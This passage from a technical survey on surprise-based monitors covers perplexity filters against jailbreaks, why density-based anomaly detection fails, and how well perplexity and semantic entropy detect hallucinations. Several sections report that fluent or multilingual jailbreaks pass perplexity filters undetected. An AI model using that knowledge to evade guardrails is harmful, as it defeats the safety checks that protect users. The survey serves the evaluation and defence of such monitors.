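Singapore English had a higher perplexity than standard English with random typing errors, although a separate model rated all five dialect versions as almost identical in meaning to the original. A perplexity ratio of 4.9 means an average of about 2.3 extra bits of surprisal per token. A program that applies dialect rules may use more dialect features than a real speaker would, but when Yang compared real tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English, the ratio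 was still 2.9. On a set of reasoning problems, it was 1.65.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher models of every size had higher perplexity on tweets associated with African American speakers than on tweets associated with white speakers. Larger models predicted both groups' tweets better, but the gap did not close. *Classist Tools* (2024) reports a similar gradient by social class in dialogue from British and American shows, with higher perplexity for lower-class characters.

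The number of false alarms these perplexity differences cause depends on the threshold. If an ordinary passage scores between 10 and 90, multiplying by 4.9 gives at most about 440. That is well below NVIDIA's threshold of 1,845.65, so a speaker of Singapore English who writes in full paragraphs should seldom trigger that filter. This estimate is rough because the passages were scored by GPT-2 and the ratio comes from newer models. False alarms are more likely with a stricter threshold, or with a short prompt that would already score a few hundred in standard English. Yang also measured higher entropy on the African American English version in 93% of paired prompts, so a score that subtracts entropy might penalise speakers of that dialect less.

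French, Polish, Hindi and Khmer all had lower perplexity than English, even though the models had certainly been trained on far more English than Khmer. This is probably partly because perplexity is averaged over tokens, and a tokeniser tends to break text in a less common script into many small pieces. After the first piece of a character or word, the rest are easy to predict, which lowers the average. The warning about non-English prompts therefore applies to filters that use GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English web pages. Replacing GPT-2 with a recent multilingual model could remove many of those false alarms but leave the ones that affect dialects of English.

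It could also make the filter less likely to flag attacks in other languages. *SoK* (2025) compares guardrails (programs that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs), including a perplexity filter that used Llama-2. The filter flagged none of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali.

### The case for a narrow filter

In the rest of that comparison, the same filter flagged only 38% of GCG attacks and none of the prompts from the eight other attack methods that *SoK* covers. Averaged over all nine methods, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 23.7% of the time without the filter and 23.9% with it. Jain and colleagues reported near-perfect detection of GCG attacks, although both teams set the threshold at the highest score in a collection of plain harmful requests. With a threshold set this way, one oddly worded request can raise it above the scores of most attacks. The two teams also used different scoring models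 and suffixes, and the published results do not show which difference mattered most.

For their August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models. They tested a perplexity filter with ten-token windows at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

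The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that no threshold could detect these attacks without rejecting most legitimate traffic. That is plausible given how fluent the prompts are, but they did not measure how often the filter flags legitimate prompts. The filter detected no attacks at any of the five thresholds, so it was almost certainly useless against this collection.

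Defenders of perplexity filters can accept these limits. Alon and Kamfonas said from the start that their method did not detect human-written jailbreaks, and Pratap and colleagues describe the result as a failure of deployment, since the filter works against the attacks it was designed for. The filter also takes little compute to run, and in the *SoK* comparison it had the lowest false-positive rate of all the guardrails on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One guardrail that judges a prompt's meaning flagged 22% of them. But this test favours a perplexity filter, because the prompts' subject matter makes them difficult, and a perplexity filter does not assess subject matter.

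Jain and colleagues also found some evidence that attackers could not easily adapt. They tested an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to keep the suffix predictable. With the optimisation methods of 2023, making the suffixes more predictable made them less effective. Once 20% of the suffixes could pass the windowed filter, they worked about as well as no suffix. The researchers left open whether better optimisers would overcome this, so the result is a weak guide to attackers in 2026.

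A narrow filter is most defensible when used alongside others that check a prompt's meaning. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one content filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique tested. Running several filters also adds up their false alarms, so it matters what happens to a flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest having another model paraphrase the prompt instead of refusing it. Paraphrasing tends to destroy an optimised suffix, which depends on its exact tokens, but usually preserves the meaning of an honest request. A person whose honest prompt was flagged would then still get an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

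## Why can an anomaly detector fail even with a perfect model of the data?

Some of the perplexity filters' false alarms occurred because GPT-2 is a poor model of what people type today. Since 2018, researchers who build anomaly detectors for images have studied whether a good enough model would make surprise a reliable alarm, and several have argued that even a perfect model of normal data would not.

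### Flagging inputs with low density

These detectors rely on a density model, which assigns a probability density to every possible input. Continuous quantities such as brightness or temperature need densities because they can take infinitely many values, each with a probability of zero. The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it, so it can be greater than 1. Adding up (integrating) the density over a region gives the region's probability.

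An engineer fits the model to normal examples by choosing the parameters that give those examples the highest average log-density. The detector then flags any new input whose density under the model, which researchers usually call the input's likelihood, is below a threshold. Christopher Bishop described this method in 1994 as a way to stop a neural network from making predictions about inputs unlike its training data.

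Much of the research on images uses normalising flows. A flow is an invertible neural network f that converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers. Training adjusts it so that the lists for normal images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The image's log-density is

log p(x) = log p_Gaussian(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

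where the last term measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. A flow computes its density exactly, so approximations in the calculation cannot explain a detector's mistakes.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They expressed the scores in bits per dimension, an image's surprisal averaged over the 3,072 numbers that encode it.

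The photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, which makes a whole image of a house number about 3,300 bits less surprising than a photograph. A detector using this model would have ranked the house numbers as more normal than the photographs.

A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing, averaging 1.83 bits per dimension on the digits and 2.96 on the clothing (fewer bits mean a higher density). Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in two other kinds of image model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a flow trained on house numbers instead did not give the photographs a higher density. For a simplified type of flow, the researchers showed that the gap depends on the mean and variance of the pixel values in each collection and on the curvature of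 the model's log-density, none of which describes what a picture shows.

The model trained on photographs gives house numbers a higher density than it gives photographs, yet its samples never look like house numbers. This is called the likelihood paradox.

### Why the densest point is almost never drawn

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has the same property. Its log-density at a point x is

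ln p(x) = −500 ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the squared distance from the centre, or the sum of the 1,000 squared coordinates. At the centre this sum is zero. In a usual sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the log-density is about 500 nats lower than at the centre. (A nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The density at the centre is therefore about 10²¹⁷ times that at a usual sample.

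Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Their usual distance from it is √1,000, or about 31.6, and more than 99% of them lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from it. This is because the region near the centre has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, while the density near the centre is at most about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at the usual distance. Similarly, 100 heads in a row was the most likely single sequence from the coin biased towards heads, but it hardly ever occurred.

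Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though samples never resemble it. They also note that an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a model of clothing images, though the model never generates all-black images.

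The paradox also occurs without a neural network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, 2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the CIFAR-10 photographs and used its density to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.02, so the house numbers nearly always had higher density than the photographs.

### Flagging scores that are too high as well as too low

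If normal inputs lie in a shell around the centre, a detector can check for the shell. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of inputs, averages their surprisals, and raises an alarm if the average is too far from the model's entropy in either direction:

|average surprisal of the batch − entropy| > ε

They estimated the entropy as the average surprisal of the training data. To set ε, they drew many random batches from normal data kept out of training, and chose a value that about 1% of those batches exceeded.

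When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It did much worse on other pairs of collections. Another type of model, a PixelCNN trained on clothing, gave images of letters almost the same range of surprisals as clothing. Even with 25 images in a batch, the test flagged about 1% of the batches of letters, no more than its intended false-alarm rate. When Glow was trained on CelebA faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces, so no value of ε could have flagged the photographs without also flagging the faces.

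Most monitors also have to judge one case at a time. Wang and colleagues compared one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests on single images, using an autoregressive network (one that predicts each pixel from earlier ones) trained on CIFAR-10. For house numbers, the two-sided test raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69. For faces, which were mostly more surprising than the CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77. The two-sided test also flags unusually low surprisal, which reduces accuracy when the foreign inputs all have high surprisal.

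A typicality test can also miss obvious patterns because it reduces the input to a single number. Wang and colleagues give the example of a list whose first two numbers are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and whose later numbers repeat those two. The squared numbers average 1, as they should for a standard Gaussian, so the list passes. Their own test checks for such repetition by measuring whether the errors left after predicting each pixel are correlated. Even with the simple Gaussian model, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95. They take this as a warning about the benchmark, since low-level pixel patterns are enough to distinguish the collections.

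### Is the model or the method at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the explanation from typicality. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of every house number is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. On this view, the paradox arises because real models are slightly wrong, and even a small error can give density to images that should have none.

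Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions are completely separate. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images, such as a camera sensor might produce, gives every possible image some density. Separation is even harder to defend for chatbot prompts, because a security researcher might paste an attacker's suffix into a legitimate message to ask what it does.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector does no better than guessing on some kind of anomaly, even if its designer knows the distribution of normal data exactly. Suppose normal traffic consists of 1,000 equally probable messages, and a faulty program sends the same one every time. A score based on probability is identical for normal and faulty traffic, so its AUROC is 0.5. A different score could detect this fault but would miss another, so the designer has to decide which anomalies matter.

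### The same objects in different coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) start from a premise most people would accept, that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how a computer encodes it. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat when it is stored in a different format, as long as the original pixels can be recovered exactly. With unlimited data, a good classifier would give the same answer in either format, and they argue that an anomaly detector should too.

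A density threshold does not meet this requirement. If an invertible function f converts x into a new representation, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. For example, suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. Every tile has a density of 1 when measured by side, but a tile of side s has a density of 1/(2s) when measured by area, which is 5 for a 10-centimetre tile and about 0.56 for a 90-centimetre one. Suppose two detectors each have a perfect model of the tiles, one using area and the other using side length. If the first flags the 5% of tiles with the lowest density, it will flag every tile with a side above 95 centimetres. The second can't rank the tiles by density because they all have the same one.

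The tile example generalises. Under mild conditions, an invertible function can turn any distribution into a uniform one. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single any out. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to give each point almost any density. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Stretching one coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point, while leaving the others unchanged, divides the density p(x) by that factor, which gives s(x). One could therefore choose a representation in which the true anomalies have high density and a group of ordinary inputs has low density.

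Requiring a representation with a familiar overall distribution, such as the Gaussian that a flow produces, does not avoid this problem in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any normal point and any anomalous one, an invertible function can swap their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The function first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region until the two points have changed places, and finally reverses the first step.

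These functions are contrived, and engineers would not choose encodings that defeat their own detectors, but Le Lan and Dinh also construct an example in ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but they are spread over 1,000 times the volume of colour values, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001. A density detector would therefore flag only the grey pixels, although a viewer would pick out the white ones.

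The theorem shows that a perfect density cannot guarantee good detection, but not how often the encodings used in practice make detection fail. Le Lan and Dinh's remedy is to use the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of anomalies or background data. A change of representation divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. This is the likelihood ratio again, with q as the rival hypothesis. An ordinary density threshold is the special case in which q is uniform, so using one amounts to guessing that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the engineer used.

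### What carries over to text

Text consists of discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities. Replacing each word with its own code number does not change the probability of any sentence, so the tile problem does not arise.

Probabilities depend on which outcomes count as the same. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 30% of the time, "Yeah" 20%, "Yep" 10% and "No" 40%. If a monitor scores each string separately, "No" is the most probable answer, with a surprisal of 1.3 bits against 1.7 for "Yes". If the monitor groups the three affirmative answers, they have a combined probability of 60% and a surprisal of 0.7 bits, so "No" becomes the more surprising reply even though the model has not changed. Le Lan and Dinh list tokenisation, the merging of a word's inflected forms and even the choice of language as arbitrary groupings of this kind.

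Designing a monitor to group an agent's commands by what they do involves the same kind of choice. The designer must judge which differences between commands matter, and cannot derive that judgment from the probabilities.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Many anomaly detectors use an image classifier instead of a density. They flag an input if the classifier has low confidence in its label, or if the input's features (the classifier's internal numerical description of it) are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because it learned only what separates cats from dogs.

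Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, so a feature-distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Classifiers can also be uncertain about images from the same source as their training data. This happened with pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that contain several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. Uncertainty separated these pictures from truly foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

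Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds on uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted over 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. One of these datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples may do no harm if the model answers them correctly. They say that handling a mild change well is often more useful than flagging it.

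Another experiment tested whether a better density model makes a better detector. It used the features that a classifier computed for ImageNet pictures, and modelled each class as a Gaussian with its own average and spread. It then made the model worse by moving the spreads step by step towards a generic default. At each step, the model fitted normal images less well but detected foreign images better.

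Zhang and colleagues use a simpler example to explain how this can happen. Normal inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect density model flags values far from 0 on either side, including −2, which is far more likely to be normal than anomalous. Its AUROC is about 0.86. If the model's centre is shifted far to the left, it describes normal inputs very badly, but the values it gives low density are now those far to the right. The AUROC rises to about 0.92, the best that any score can achieve here. The bad model does better because its error happens to contain information about where the anomalies are. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when normal and anomalous inputs overlap, a model proportional to the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the density of anomalies, detects them at least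 as well as the true density of normal inputs p(x), and usually better.

### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Density models still detect anomalies well on some data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (February 2026), Kim, Phee and Yoon used 47 datasets arranged in rows and columns, such as measurements from instruments. They trained a simple flow on half the normal rows of each dataset and ranked the remaining rows by likelihood. The mean AUROC was 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for the best of the 13 other detectors they tried. Plain likelihood also did better than the typicality test.

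The AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, so Kim and colleagues attribute that result to the dataset's difficulty rather than to the likelihood paradox.

Their explanation begins with a formula for the average surprisal under a perfect model. Call the normal distribution P and the anomalous one Q. Normal inputs have an average surprisal equal to the entropy of P, written H(P), and for anomalies the average is

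H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P and is never negative. Anomalies therefore look less surprising than normal inputs, on average, whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than this divergence. House numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so this condition is plausible for them.

The gap can grow with the number of dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the centre's advantage was half a nat per dimension, or 500 nats in 1,000 dimensions but only 5 in ten. Most of the 47 datasets have fewer than 100 columns. Columns also tend to be less closely related than neighbouring pixels. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, vary in only about 11 independent ways, while a table of telescope readings with ten columns varies in 7.

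Dimension does not fully explain the failure. When the researchers compressed the images in another photograph collection from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than guessing. The averages also somewhat overstate how well every detector in the comparison would perform in practice, because Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings by its mean AUROC on these same datasets, which an operator without labelled anomalies could not do.

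The flow was also tested on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to summarise a picture or text. Its AUROC was 0.76 on news articles but 0.50 on film reviews, where the best of the other deep-learning detectors reached only 0.54. Anomalies can therefore be hard to detect even when there is no paradox.

### Two repairs from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, try to correct the difference in entropy directly. Their method compares each new image with stored normal images, using a separate network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. It then adds random noise to the image, adding more when the image is less like its closest match. Noise is hard to predict, so the flow, which supplies the final score, gives unfamiliar images a lower likelihood. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting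 images of house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

The flow contributed little to this result. The similarity score alone had an AUROC of 0.995, and giving the flow only noise of the chosen strength, with no image, produced 0.994. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their method does not surpass the similarity score. They also tested the method with the real similarities replaced by random numbers that separated the groups less well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The combined method then reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But this test used a flow trained on house numbers, for which plain likelihood without added noise had scored above 0.99.

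*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) replaces the likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test. A flow converts a normal image into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. One image therefore provides enough numbers for the test. The method checks whether the numbers have the right spread and whether they contain repeating patterns, then uses the more abnormal result. The all-zero centre of the Gaussian would fail, because 1,000 zeros have no spread. The table shows the method's AUROCs for single images.

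| Flow trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

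The improvement is large for house numbers and more modest for faces shown to the CIFAR-10 model. Bomatter and colleagues also found a recurring false alarm. The test flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs because the flow fails to turn their large areas of plain background into proper noise.

Le Lan and Dinh's result about exchanging two points also applies to the goodness-of-fit test. Given a perfect flow, one can construct another perfect flow that converts a particular anomaly into the list of numbers the first flow produced for a normal image, so the anomaly would pass the test. The test's success on real images therefore depends on how trained networks process unfamiliar images, which researchers must determine by experiment for each kind of model and data.

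## When does low probability in a model's own answer point to a mistake?

When a model scores its own answer, low probability means that the model would seldom produce the same text again. A correct answer can have low probability because it contains a rare name or technical term, because it could be worded well in many other ways, or because the question has many good answers, as when someone asks for the name of a European river. The model may also have guessed correctly without knowing the answer.

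Low probability suggests a mistake when the model doesn't know the answer, but not when it knows the answer and could phrase it in several ways. Suppose a model has no information about the weekday on which an obscure treaty was signed, and gives each day a probability of 1/7. Whichever day it draws, right or wrong, has a surprisal of 2.8 bits. So does each phrasing of a well-known fact that the model could state in seven equally likely ways. The guess about the weekday will be wrong six times in seven, while the well-known fact is right in any phrasing.

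Kang and colleagues use the standard names for this difference. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variety in the data itself, such as several equally valid responses, and more training cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and is the kind closely tied to hallucination. In theory, one can separate them by consulting many models that all fit the training data:

entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the single models + disagreement among the models

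If someone asks for one chamber of the US Congress, every model might split its probability evenly between "Senate" and "House". The pooled entropy is 1 bit, all of it from uncertainty within each model. If someone asks whether an obscure bridge is made of steel or stone, half the models might put all their probability on steel and half on stone. The pooled entropy is again 1 bit, but it all comes from disagreement between models, and each model alone would look certain. Training many copies of a large language model costs too much, so a monitor usually has only one model's probabilities.

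### Rare words and surprising words

A word that occurs once per million words has a surprisal of about 20 bits for a model that ignores context. Context can reduce this to almost nothing, as it should for "Ouagadougou" after "The capital of Burkina Faso is". In practice, context doesn't fully remove the effect of rarity.

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured how closely surprisal follows word rarity. They took 15,155 metaphorical words from English texts, such as those in "The arrested water shone and danced", and computed each word's surprisal in its sentence. They used eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. They then compared surprisal with rarity, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency. The rank correlation (1 means an identical ordering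 and 0 no relation) was between 0.40 and 0.61, and it was lower for larger models.

After 128 training steps, the smallest model's surprisal at a word had a correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the training data, presumably because the model had learned which words are common but little about context. The correlation later settled near 0.60.

Earlier research had found that surprisal predicts how novel people judge a metaphor to be. Momen and Zarrieß found that plain word frequency predicts it better. Frequency separated novel metaphors from conventional ones with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.83 for surprisal from the smallest model after full training. Surprisal did best early in training, when it was nearly a measure of word rarity. Momen and Zarrieß therefore warn against treating surprisal's success as evidence about predictability in context.

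The metaphor research used human writing, so the correlations between surprisal and word frequency may differ for a chatbot's answers. Some correlation is also appropriate, since a good model should expect rare words less often. But a test of a monitor can go wrong in the same way as the metaphor research. If the wrong answers in the test happen to contain more unusual names, a surprise score will seem to detect errors when it is partly measuring how rare the words are. Scoring the same answers by word frequency alone would show how much of the result depends on rarity. The problem is probably worse with small scoring models, because their surprisal follows word frequency more closely.

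A surprisal score also doesn't show why a word was improbable. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) looked for reasons inside three older language models. They fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer and measured how improbable each word's activations were. This score mostly followed word rarity in the lower layers, and less so in the higher ones. In the best-performing model, grammatical errors raised the score at earlier layers than mismatches of meaning did. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as "the customer served the waitress", did not raise it at any intermediate layer. Many factual errors are of this kind, with correct grammar and ordinary words.

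### One answer in many wordings

Suppose a model can phrase the right answer in five ways, each with a probability of 14%. One wrong answer has a single phrasing with a probability of 20%, and another has the remaining 10%. The model is right 70% of the time, but a program that always chose the most likely string would always give the first wrong answer. That answer has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, while each correct phrasing has 2.8, so a monitor that ranks strings by surprisal would treat it as safer than any of the right ones.

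*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer split its probability in multiple-choice tests, where researchers take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the listed option is "computer", some of the probability for that answer goes to "PC". The paper's remedy is to compare each option's probability with its probability in the context of the task in general, which also reduces the advantage of common words.

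*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the probability that synonyms take:

lost probability = Σ [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the listed wording)], summed over the options

Suppose a model gives a correct answer 70% probability, split evenly across five phrasings, and gives a wrong answer 20%. A test that lists only one of the correct phrasings counts 14% for the correct answer and misses the other 56%. Such an omission can change which option ranks first only if the unlisted strings hold at least as much probability as the gap between the top two listed options. Here they hold 66% and the gap is 6 points, so it can. If the listed options had 60% and 37%, the unlisted strings would hold only 3%, which could not close the 23-point gap.

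Wording also affects the scores of free-form answers, which aren't chosen from a list. Perplexity averages over tokens, so wording affects it most in short answers, which researchers use most often to test these scores.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is the best-known attempt to remove the effect of wording. The monitor puts the same question to the model several times and collects K answers. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each follows from the other. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the probability of a cluster is its share of the answers:

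pₖ = (number of answers in cluster k) / K

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Other versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it. In the example above, the entropy over strings is 2.8 bits. Grouping the five correct phrasings into one cluster with 70% probability reduces it to 1.2 bits, which reflects only the uncertainty about which answer is right.

Estimating semantic entropy by counting the answers in each cluster gives a coarse score when there are few samples. Five answers can form clusters in only seven combinations of sizes, from one cluster of five to five clusters of one, so the score can take only seven values. Each question also gets a single score, which can show that the question is risky but not which answers are wrong. If the model gives the right answer seven times in ten, the three wrong answers get the same semantic entropy as the seven right ones.

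Grouping answers by meaning does not help when a question has many good answers. If someone asks for the name of a river, a model that knows many rivers will have high semantic entropy, because "the Danube" and "the Loire" do not follow from each other. Grouping also does not help when the model repeats the same mistake, since five identical errors form one cluster and have an entropy of zero.

### Where recent tests place the two scores

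Tests from 2025 and 2026 disagree about semantic entropy. It came close to the top in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which drew ten answers per question from each of three models on four sets of questions. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77, against 0.62 to 0.66 for length-normalised entropy, an uncertainty score that ignores meaning. The study counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, which can mislabel a correct answer that is worded differently.

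Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.80 for semantic entropy on trivia questions, with both Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.68 on biographies, where a single answer contains many claims. None of the other methods they tried exceeded 0.72 on biographies.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) directly compares perplexity with semantic entropy, using another language model to label answers as right or wrong. Perplexity had a higher AUROC on all eight question sets with GPT-4o-mini and on five of the eight with Llama-3 8B. Neither score was strong, and perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 across these sixteen tests. The paper also compares the entropy of individual tokens in wrong and right answers, using ten models and all eight question sets. In the median case, even the best cutoff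 separated the two groups by only 10 percentage points.

The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark built from 17 datasets that cover questions, summaries, mathematics, code and the tool calls of AI agents. *OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors, one of them in two variants, on the same answers from four models. The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets, and the rank among the 17 entries.

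| Model that wrote the answers | Perplexity | Rank | Semantic entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 10th | 0.62 | 13th |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 5th | 0.60 | 16th |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 5th | 0.59 | 15th |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 | 6th | 0.58 | 16th |

For three of the four models, most of the detectors that ranked above perplexity were classifiers trained on the model's internal states using labelled or scored examples. Among methods that need no such training, perplexity ranked first for Llama-3.1-8B and second for both Qwen models, behind asking the model to judge its own answer. Perplexity was also faster than semantic entropy, which needed five extra answers per question. On a sample of four datasets, scoring up to 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 444 seconds with semantic entropy.

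The average combines very different results across tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 on tool calls but only 0.64 on summaries and on code. With Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROC was 0.79 on multilingual questions but 0.51, barely better than guessing, on problems that require a mathematical theorem.

Semantic entropy's low rank may partly reflect how the researchers implemented it. They used five samples where Wang, Wei and colleagues used ten, and they compared meanings with a different model from the one used in some earlier work. On trivia questions, its AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.71, below the 0.80 that Kang and colleagues measured with the closely related Llama-3 8B. No test has isolated the cause, but the evidence for choosing semantic entropy over plain perplexity is weaker than the method's reputation suggests.

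A more serious limitation for anyone choosing a monitor is that *OpenHalDet* uses the test set to fix the direction of each score, so every AUROC it reports is at least 0.5. A score that pointed the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.2, would appear as 0.8. An operator has to decide in advance whether high or low perplexity should trigger an alarm, and the benchmark cannot show when that decision would be wrong.

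### When the retrieved documents are too thin

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (October 2026), Ansari and Agrahari found such reversals in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search program retrieves passages relevant to a question and the model receives them along with the question. In their study, a hallucination is an answer that the passages do not support, even if it happens to be true.

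Their first experiment used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. They got supported answers by letting each model answer normally, and unsupported ones by having it make one small change that the passages did not justify, such as a different date, an invented link between two facts or a plausible extra detail. They kept a changed answer only if a judge model also classified it as unsupported.

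They also matched the two groups by word count, because a detector can otherwise succeed on length alone if false answers tend to be longer or shorter. After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set, each with 746 to 2,208 answers. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight.

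These figures probably overstate how well perplexity detects natural mistakes. An edit inserts a detail that conflicts with or goes beyond the passages, whether or not the model would have written it unprompted, while a natural mistake is the model's own output, often written because the model assigned it a high probability.

The second experiment used natural mistakes. The researchers gave the models only the highest-ranked passage and had a judge model label the answers. The AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and to 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD. In these two settings, unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. The AUROC recovered when the researchers added a second passage.

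| Passages supplied | Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA: AUROC | Unsupported answers | Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD: AUROC | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 71 of 100 | 0.200 | 93 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 30 of 100 | 0.757 | 43 of 100 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 32 of 100 | 0.759 | 43 of 100 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 26 of 100 | 0.827 | 48 of 100 |

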